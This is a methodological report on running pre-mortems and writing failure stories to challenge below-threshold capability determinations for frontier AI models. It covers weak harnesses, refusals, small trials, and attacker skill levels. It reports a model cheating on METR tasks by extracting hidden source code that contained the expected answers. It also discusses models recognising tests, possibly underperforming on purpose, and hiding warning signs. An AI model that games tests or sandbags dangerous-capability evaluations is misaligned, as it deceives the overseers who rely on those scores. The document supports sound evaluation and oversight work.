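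If specialists object that the scenario is impossible, the facilitator shouldn't negotiate over it, but can ask which numbered premise makes it impossible and then invite everyone to attack that premise. Participants should describe the attacker's methods in no more detail than the threat model does. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions only where doing so would not alert malicious actors to new ways to cause harm, and the same caution applies to a written collection of failure stories.

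### The session

Koller and Lovallo advise companies not to let the chief executive or the project's champion run a pre-mortem. They prefer a respected person, from inside or outside the company, who has no stake in the result. For a capability determination, that excludes the lead assessor and the executive who will approve the release.

They also hold pre-mortems only after the decision to go ahead, to reduce risks and not to reopen the decision. People have less reason to hold back when nothing they say can stop the project. A developer checking a determination can't give them that assurance, because a convincing story may delay a product. The best time for the session is probably after the assessors have drafted the determination and before anyone has signed it or announced a release date.

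Klein starts with a briefing on the plan. For a below-threshold determination, participants receive the numbered premises and the evidence in advance, and an assessor answers factual questions without defending the conclusion. This format is based on practice, since the experiments described in the previous section didn't compare ways of briefing participants.

The facilitator then reads out the harm premise as fact. This step has the most direct experimental support for producing more reasons and lowering confidence.

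Next, everyone writes down explanations for the failure, alone and in silence, including those they would normally keep to themselves. In one session that Klein describes, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. In another, a senior executive blamed a lack of time to prepare for an upcoming corporate review, although nobody had mentioned time during a 90-minute kickoff meeting. Evaluators working to a release date may also be worried about time. They will need longer than Klein's few minutes to write, because a failure story has to connect an error to a harm rather than give a one-line reason.

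The support for silent writing is indirect and comes from the finding that people brainstorm more unique ideas alone than in groups. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes a "brainwriting premortem", used in health research, in which participants imagine that a new clinic procedure has failed and exchange their ideas in writing rather than aloud. That format could suit junior staff who have to contradict a senior scientist.

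In Klein's version, people then read aloud from their lists, starting with the project manager. If the lead assessor goes first and admits to a real mistake, others may find it easier to follow. This is a sensible guess from practice, without experimental support. Collecting the written lists before the reading starts would be prudent, so that nobody quietly drops a story after hearing the boss's view.

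The last step is to consolidate the failure stories, and there may be many of them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams with 68 members in total averaged 17.8 unique reasons for the failure of their projects. The facilitator should merge two stories only when the same premise fails in the same way in both. Two stories about weak elicitation may look alike, but they need different tests if the cause is a missing tool in one and too few attempts in the other.

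The game developers immediately proposed an average of 16.7 remedies, and the clinic exercise also ends with solutions. Assessors should postpone proposing solutions, because thinking of a better test can restore their confidence before anyone has run it.

Anyone who shortens the procedure is guessing about what to keep, because the torpedo experiment compared whole procedures and not single steps.

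### Three rounds of challengers

Barrett and colleagues base their review process on motivated reasoning, the psychological finding that people's motives can distort their judgment. People can be motivated to reach an accurate answer or a particular one, and a developer writing a safety case for its own product may well want to show that the product is safe. The distortion can begin long before anyone writes a conclusion, because evaluators who expect a model to be harmless may unknowingly choose proxy tasks that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability.

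Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible for one side because a prosecutor will argue for the other. They do not ask the developer to become impartial. They hope that challengers, who have the opposite goal, will therefore have the opposite biases.

One proposal puts the pre-mortem in the first of three rounds, which is run by the team that built the case. Before it starts, the organisation should make sure the team includes people from different professions. For a cyber case, the suggested minimum is cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI. The participants need the material that a polished report leaves out, such as logs of failed runs, abandoned tests and discounted results, and only they know where to look for it.

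In the second round, the organisation appoints internal challengers who know the subject but did not help build the case. They should read the numbered premises, the evidence, and enough of the test transcripts and settings to check the premises against the evidence. They should write their own stories before seeing the first round's, because otherwise they may spend their time refining the team's existing worries.

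Outside reviewers carry out the third round. They may work for evaluation organisations or government agencies, or independently. They lack insiders' background knowledge, so they need a fuller file. The review of DeepMind's safety case is a good guide to what the file should contain: the decision the case supports, the definition of harm, a description of the system and its users, the period of validity, and the developer's own hazard analysis. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They first read the case independently and noted concerns, then analysed its structure together.

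Outside reviewers can find gaps in a developer's argument. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had involved no stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither case involved AI, but in both, a single accepted change made through a privileged route did enormous damage. DeepMind's argument would have had this gap even if its tests of stealth had been flawless.

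The developer revises the case after each round and records any doubts it can't resolve. It should keep the earlier versions so that later challengers can see which premises changed and whether a new definition merely excludes an inconvenient story.

The evidence for the three rounds is mainly practitioners' reports. In one that Barrett and colleagues cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch, and someone involved said they found it because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The courtroom comparison is also limited, because biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions, and outside reviewers who trained in the same field may trust the same bad proxy task. The three rounds also supply only advocates, with no one to act as judge.

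### The checklist, after the free writing

Barrett and colleagues list 19 kinds of defeater under four headings. The prompts below adapt one from each heading to a capability determination.

| Heading | Kinds | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | 4 | Does "uplift" mean the same thing in the threshold as in the test scores? |
| Future-related uncertainty | 6 | Could an attacker combine the model with AI tools that nobody has disclosed? |
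| Completeness uncertainty | 3 | Does the determination rely on an assumption that conflicts with another of the developer's safety cases? |
| Cognitive biases | 6 | Did the assessors choose an especially difficult proxy task? |

The checklist comes without instructions on when to use it. Participants should see it only after the free writing, when they have run out of stories, because people who see examples first tend to stay close to them. They may also stop looking for causes once they reach the last of its 19 items. The checklist has no heading for faults in the tests themselves, and it mentions whether evaluators drew out enough of the model's capabilities only in examples of two biases, overconfidence and deference to authority. A group that started from the checklist might never discuss the broken tool that one evaluator remembers.

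*Developing a single-session strategy for the implementation of take-home naloxone* describes a pre-mortem in which pharmacists considered why colleagues were failing to supply naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The organisers gave no examples at first, to avoid leading the participants, and later offered scenarios to help them think more widely. They didn't test whether the order made a difference.

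An experiment on a very different task suggests that showing participants a checklist before they write their failure stories can make the stories more alike. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked people to write creative metaphors. People who received ideas from an AI at the start produced a significantly more uniform set of metaphors than people who worked without one. When people thought of a metaphor first and used the AI only to help explain it, the set was about as varied as the one written without AI. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment didn't test failure stories or checklists, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Still, it makes sense to hold the checklist back until the stories are written, because waiting does no harm and participants can't unsee the list.

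### Language models as extra generators

Engineers have been trying for some years to automate the search for defeaters, because people find the work slow, laborious and easy to get wrong (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, 2024). *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether automation was feasible on two existing assurance cases. Today's models are far stronger, so a developer has less reason to worry about getting enough stories than about whether they differ from one another.

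Dong and Yakura also had three models imitate their human writers, using each person's age, education, first language and other background. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, and the best model reached only 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI. A developer therefore can't assume that a model playing a plant pathologist, a customs officer and a retired chemist will give answers that vary as much as those of three real people. Using several companies' models may not help much, because *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers converged on similar ideas.

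The way people prompt models may explain much of the uniformity in their ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that separate sessions with a model usually produce less varied product ideas than separate people do. But when the researchers combined step-by-step reasoning with a second prompting strategy, the models' ideas became more varied than the humans'. None of these experiments involved looking for errors in a capability assessment, and the stories a model produces could be varied but still bad.

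Work by Reber and colleagues gives some idea of how many independent assessments of the same test results a developer should run when using models to compare them. For basketball games, the median number of distinct disagreements rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. Five forecasts revealed 61% of the disagreements found with all nine. For Metaculus questions, by contrast, the number settled at about five. No fixed number suits every case, so a developer should keep adding assessments until new ones stop producing new disagreements.

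Models can also base scenarios on real events. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product, then has a language model write scenarios of how something similar could happen there. Its incident rankings beat a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, though a language model judged them. In a study with 21 people, participants considered a wider range of risks and made more use of evidence from incidents. The system was designed for ordinary AI products, which have many past incidents to search, but there may be none for a new kind of weapon.

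In all these uses, people should write first. A model can then add stories that the group missed, which the facilitator can label as the model's. The model shouldn't rewrite the human stories before the facilitator has merged duplicates, because two different errors described in similar prose are easy to mistake for one. Dong and Yakura found that the metaphors and their explanations, measured together, were more alike when AI had helped with the explanations, even though the underlying ideas stayed varied.

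Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated safety documents can appear coherent even when no person really understands them. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain an argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. A lighter version would work in a pre-mortem, where a machine-written story would enter the record only once a participant can explain it without notes and predict what the assessors would find if it were true.

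### A record for each story

Each story that survives consolidation gets an entry with four parts. The example below concerns Mythos 5.1 and is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise broken | 4: the model's remaining weaknesses would stop the team |
| Mechanism | The assessors treated mistakes that only an expert would catch as disqualifying. They judged answers one at a time, but the group asked each question many times and discarded any answer that the others contradicted, so it caught most of the mistakes without an expert. |
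| What should already be visible | In transcripts from the crop exercise, generalists sometimes corrected the model by asking again. Where the model made a serious mistake, its repeated answers disagreed. |
| Test that would tell | On harmless questions with known answers, give generalists one answer or twenty, and count the serious mistakes they accept. If twenty answers don't help them, the story is probably wrong. |

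The mechanism has to connect something the assessors did to something the attacker could then do. "The proxy tasks were poor" is too vague to check, because it is true of any assessment to some degree. The third part refers to evidence that already exists, so someone can often look for it the same afternoon. The last part should state in advance which result would count against the story, or its author can explain away any result. If nobody can think of a test, the entry stays in the record with that part blank, as a doubt the developer has not resolved.

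## Failure stories in which testing understated the model

A developer can choose the right threat model and still underestimate a model's capabilities. In these failure stories, the model could already give the help described in the harm premise, but the tests did not elicit it or the assessors misread the results. One possible mechanism is evaluation software that deletes the model's reasoning after every step. Each mechanism should leave its own trace in the evaluation record (the settings, transcripts, scores and abandoned runs that the developer keeps).

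### Weak elicitation

Evaluators connect a model to a test through a harness, software that passes the model each observation, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. A poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is.

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from its Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

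The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
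| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have raised the effort from low to max, gained 45 points and believed that the elicitation was thorough, but the score would still have been 36 points too low. Spending more money would not have helped, since the better harness was cheaper at every effort level. At max effort, it cost about $17,000 to run, while the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

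OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two settings that avoid these problems, both of which it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

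ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, and ARC Prize has a good reason to use its Standard harness, which is to compare different companies' models under equal conditions. But a capability determination concerns how much an attacker could get out of one particular model, and attackers can use whichever settings work best. In one plausible failure story, the assessors kept an old harness so they could compare their results with the previous year's.

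In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task and uses a simple harness to keep results comparable over time. AISI warns that this setup understates what models can do. When it allowed 50 million tokens on some of its private cyber tests, both older and newer models improved substantially.

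Better harnesses have also made a large difference to a dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. With a new harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, apparently discusses the same case. He notes that the model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that the developer's argument for ruling them out was wrong.

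Stein-Perlman also compares results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one part, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the difference between evaluators may have causes other than elicitation.

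If weak elicitation misled the assessors, a challenger should find signs of it in the settings and transcripts. Runs may end because they reached a limit, the model may repeat work it has already done, or a correct answer may score zero because of its format. Another sign is a score still rising when the budget runs out. AISI saw this when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks with up to 100 million tokens, and expected further improvement beyond that.

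### Refusals counted as inability

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets the same score as one that can't answer it, so a low score can be misleading. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, its researchers tested the larger model on free-response questions about biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to use a web browser well, it beat their approximate baseline for human experts.

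Attackers can remove refusals from a model they have downloaded, and they can often get around other models' refusals with carefully written prompts. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers test each model both with and without its safeguards. If two models refuse every dangerous request but only one is capable of helping, their scores with safeguards will be identical. The model that can't help is probably safe to release for download, while the capable one may be safe only behind an interface that the developer controls.

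Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' reports and found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place. Meta had described tests "without guardrails" in which the models still refused some requests. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to versions with safeguards.

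Practice has improved since then. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's experts used a helpful-only version for most of their work on Mythos 5.1. A failure story about refusals is now more likely to involve a supposedly unrestricted version that still holds back on the most sensitive questions. Challengers can check this by counting the refusals among the failed answers. Vague answers take more judgment, because they may result from either caution or ignorance.

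### No further training

An attacker who has a model's weights can also train it for the harmful task. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how much this would add. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

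For biology, the researchers trained the model to browse the web and answer specialist questions. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had written training data to address that weakness.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor the stronger comparison model, OpenAI o3, succeeded without hints. Several other methods of elicitation added no more than four percentage points. The researchers attributed many failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively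 in these general skills, which left little for training on hacking puzzles to improve.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the specially trained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk.

This study is good evidence that models do not always have a large hidden ability. A challenger who blames a lack of further training should explain what the tested version was missing. Training may add a great deal to a model that refuses, but very little to one that already tries hard and has suitable tools.

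The study has limitations that could support a failure story, and it lists several of them. The training sets were small, the harness was simple, and the researchers didn't restore the biological data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold. If that judgment was wrong, being weaker than o3 is less reassuring. The determination for Claude Opus 5.5 depends on the one for Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

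### Too few attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 0.02 of success, an evaluator who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing only failures (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). An attacker who tries 100 times with the same model has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

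The formula also gives the highest success rate that is reasonably consistent with a run of failures. After ten failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which ten failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.26, so a score of zero out of ten doesn't rule out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. With more attempts, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Bringing it below 2% would take 149 consecutive failures.

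Evaluators rarely run that many attempts at long tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and it did so three times. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate.

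If the true success rate was 30%, the chance of seeing no successes was 3% with ten attempts and would have been 34% with three. For a model with a true rate of 5%, even ten attempts would produce no successes 60% of the time. AISI also reports how many steps models complete, which helps when no attempt fully succeeds. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

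AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier checkpoint. This is weak evidence that the model had improved, because two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time by chance. AISI also had other evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it.

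"Cooling Tower" also shows why assessors need to know how a model failed. AISI designed it around industrial control systems, but the earlier checkpoint got stuck before reaching them, in the ordinary office network. AISI pointed out that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but a model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge may fail in the same way a thousand times. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced attackers searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The right number of attempts for a test depends on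 the attacker's resources and situation.

Repeated attempts also help only people who can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but a novice with a hundred different laboratory protocols may have no way to pick the right one. A group could instead choose the most common answer, but when Wallace and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss on a multiple-choice biology test, the score did not improve. This is weak evidence against the invented story about Mythos 5.1, in which a group caught the model's mistakes by asking each question many times. Mythos 5.1 is a much newer model than gpt-oss, and the researchers only counted answers, while a group of people could compare the reasoning behind them.

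The way an evaluator scores repeated attempts can matter as much as the number of attempts. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Even under this cautious rule, a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten tries about 35% of the time.

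A challenger checking a story about too few attempts needs to know how many attempts were behind each score, including any that the evaluators left out. The story is more credible if the model nearly succeeded on some runs and the runs failed at different points. If every run stopped at the same obstacle, further attempts would probably have stopped there too.

### Human trials that are too small

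Testing people with and without a model measures uplift more directly than testing the model alone. But these trials are expensive, so they tend to be small, and assessors may read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received no scientific guidance and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

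Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with access having any effect from greatly lowering the success rate to more than doubling it. If just three more people with access had finished, the result would have reversed, with a ratio of 1.38.

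Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Afterwards they calculated that a trial this small had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

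The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. People with access to the models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This evidence is weaker than the planned comparison would have been with enough completions, but most of it suggests a modest benefit.

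The trial makes an uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for novices like these, using mid-2025 models for eight weeks in a fully stocked laboratory. It can't rule out a doubling, and it can't show what experts could do, or what anyone could do with the much stronger models now available. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Whether such a result supports a below-threshold determination depends on how much uplift the threshold allows, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold refers to significant help without giving a figure.

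A challenger might object that the participants used the models badly. Some evidence supports this, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and some hardly used the models at all. However, the models frequently gave wrong answers in one task, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were also no more successful at another task, growing cells, which was the only one with enough successes for that comparison. The comparison isn't decisive, because people who were struggling may have turned to the models more often.

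If a developer relied too heavily on a trial like this, the record would show a control-group success rate well below the planned rate. The summary given to decision-makers might also report the p-value without the confidence interval.

### The wrong version or the wrong score

Developers often keep working on a model while evaluators test it, so the released version may be more capable than the one in the test report. AISI drew this lesson from its two tests of Mythos Preview, noting that a large jump in capability does not always require a new model release. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss that they considered similar in capability to the released one. That may well be reasonable, but it is an additional assumption that challengers can question. They can check it by comparing the version and date on each test result with those of the release, and by asking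 what training happened in between.

Evaluators can also test the right version and then score it in a way that hides its ability. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

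| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Discarding them avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The standard method could be especially misleading for a determination about cyber risk, because a model that breaks into the test environment may be demonstrating the skill the assessors are looking for.

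METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its conclusion did not depend on choosing one of the three figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's finding can't establish that, since a model could be above High and still below Critical.

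Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. If a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, its low score would not show that it lacked them. Barnett and Thiergart think that further training might reveal the hidden ability where people can supply examples of good work, such as known software flaws. They doubt this would work for abilities beyond human knowledge, because nobody could write the examples. Challengers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Finding none would not rule out that the model recognised the test, since METR warns that future models may show fewer warning signs because they have learned to hide them.

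### Results that do not support the verdict

Sometimes the tests may be sound, and the error is in the conclusion drawn from the results. Stein-Perlman's main criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025 was that they mostly didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that the models were safe.

OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to no longer being able to distinguish between models. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices but had not crossed the threshold. Stein-Perlman couldn't find an explanation of how OpenAI reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

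Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance, so readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Anthropic had written about Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman found no mention of this in Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models.

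One reader replied that companies are right to set a very high bar, because existing tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or to learn as it works. A model can therefore do well on them and still be of little use in practice. This could justify some of the verdicts, but a company would have to make the argument and give evidence for it. The reply doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's complaint, which was largely that companies hadn't explained their verdicts.

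A more general defence is that capability tests give only lower bounds, so assessors should allow a margin for what the tests missed. Barnett and Thiergart agree that the tests give only lower bounds, since a model may fail a test only because nobody found the right method. They conclude that safeguards must cover more than the demonstrated capabilities, but that nobody can be certain how much more.

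A below-threshold determination needs an upper bound, so it depends heavily on the size of the margin. Results from other models give little help in setting the margin because the gains vary so widely. Better elicitation added at most four percentage points to gpt-oss's score on hacking puzzles, 36 to Astra's at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3, and 66 to GPT-4 Turbo's on software flaws, even with a single attempt. A developer can estimate the margin better by improving the harness, tools and training and seeing how much scores rise on its own proxy tasks. If they barely rise after several serious attempts, a smaller margin is easier to defend, though a better method may still exist.

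Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers could, not find everything it could do. Being able to train the model further or use a version without refusals may give evaluators that advantage, but they lose much of it if someone steals the weights. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations would overlook important threats or underestimate models' abilities.

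In a pre-mortem, the sign of an unsupported verdict is that the assessors recorded the scores and the conclusion but never wrote down what score would have reversed it. Mowshowitz made this kind of objection to the CB-2 determination for Mythos 5.2. Challengers inside the company can ask the assessors what they would have accepted as evidence of danger, and compare the answer with anything the company wrote before it saw the results.

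Outside challengers often have less information. *Audit Cards* (2025) says that most evaluation reports omit important context, such as what kind of access the evaluators had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests, and calls for more transparency where reporting is still limited. Confidentiality agreements can restrict what evaluators publish even when they have good access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

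## Failure stories in which the attacker, the route or the conditions of use were wrong

Assessors can measure a model accurately and still misjudge the danger, because a test result applies only to the people, tasks and conditions in the test. In these failure stories, the scores were right, but the attacker was not the kind the assessors had assumed, took a route they hadn't considered, or used the model in conditions that didn't exist when they tested it.

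Challengers who tell such a story should say whether it means the determination was false. Sometimes it does, because the model met the threshold's definition and the assessors tested for something else. In other cases the determination was true, and the harm came from an attacker the threshold doesn't cover. A developer can correct a false determination with better tests, but it has to rewrite the threshold to fix a gap in it.

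### The wrong attacker

The same model can be almost useless to one group and decisive for another. Suppose a project has two stages, design and laboratory work, and the model helps only with design. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Success at design, without and with the model | Success in the laboratory | Overall success without the model | Overall success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
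| Novices | 10%, 80% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Trained team | 10%, 80% | 60% | 6% | 48% |
| Team with a top specialist | 80%, 85% | 90% | 72% | 76.5% |

The novices gain 0.7 percentage points, because they would fail in the laboratory even with a perfect design. The specialist's team gains 4.5 points, because it could already do most of the design work. The trained team gains 42 points. A developer that ran a trial with novices and then interviewed top specialists would find little uplift in either group and could miss the much larger uplift for people in between. Comparing ratios would also mislead the developer, because the model makes both the novices and the trained team eight times as likely to succeed.

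Small gains also add up when many people try. If 200 groups of novices each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% without the model (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and 80% with it (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). An assessor who considered a single group would have reported an increase of only 0.7 percentage points. The attempts may not be independent, though. If all the groups need the same scarce material and none can get it, the number of groups hardly matters. Evaluators can't learn from the model how many groups will try, so that estimate has to come from people who study attackers.

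Some of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, fits the pattern in the table. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that the model provided more capability to chemists with more expertise. In biology, its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Non-experts also benefited. PhD chemists working outside their specialism did better with the model than those with only the internet, but the comparison included just seven people with the model and three without. Anthropic also wrote that the model's scientific performance dropped quickly when the user steered it badly.

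A reassuring result for unskilled attackers may not hold for skilled ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gave limited uplift to attackers who "otherwise lack the ability" to develop chemical or biological weapons. People who already have part of that ability could gain more.

Challengers can check a story about the wrong attacker by first comparing the trial participants with the people the threat model describes. The developer can then give the same harmless task to people at several skill levels, with half of each group working without the model. The story becomes more credible if the uplift is much larger at a level the original trials left out, and less credible if it is about the same at every level. If the main rival explanation, weak elicitation, is correct instead, a better harness should also improve the results of the people the developer had already tested.

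### What the wording of CB-2 decided

Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that the model did not cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These conclusions seem hard to reconcile, though Anthropic called the CB-2 decision a much less clear judgment than for earlier models.

Both conclusions can be true, because CB-2 is about replacing a scarce specialist, and a model can give a lot of help to a team of experts without replacing any of them. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It added that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

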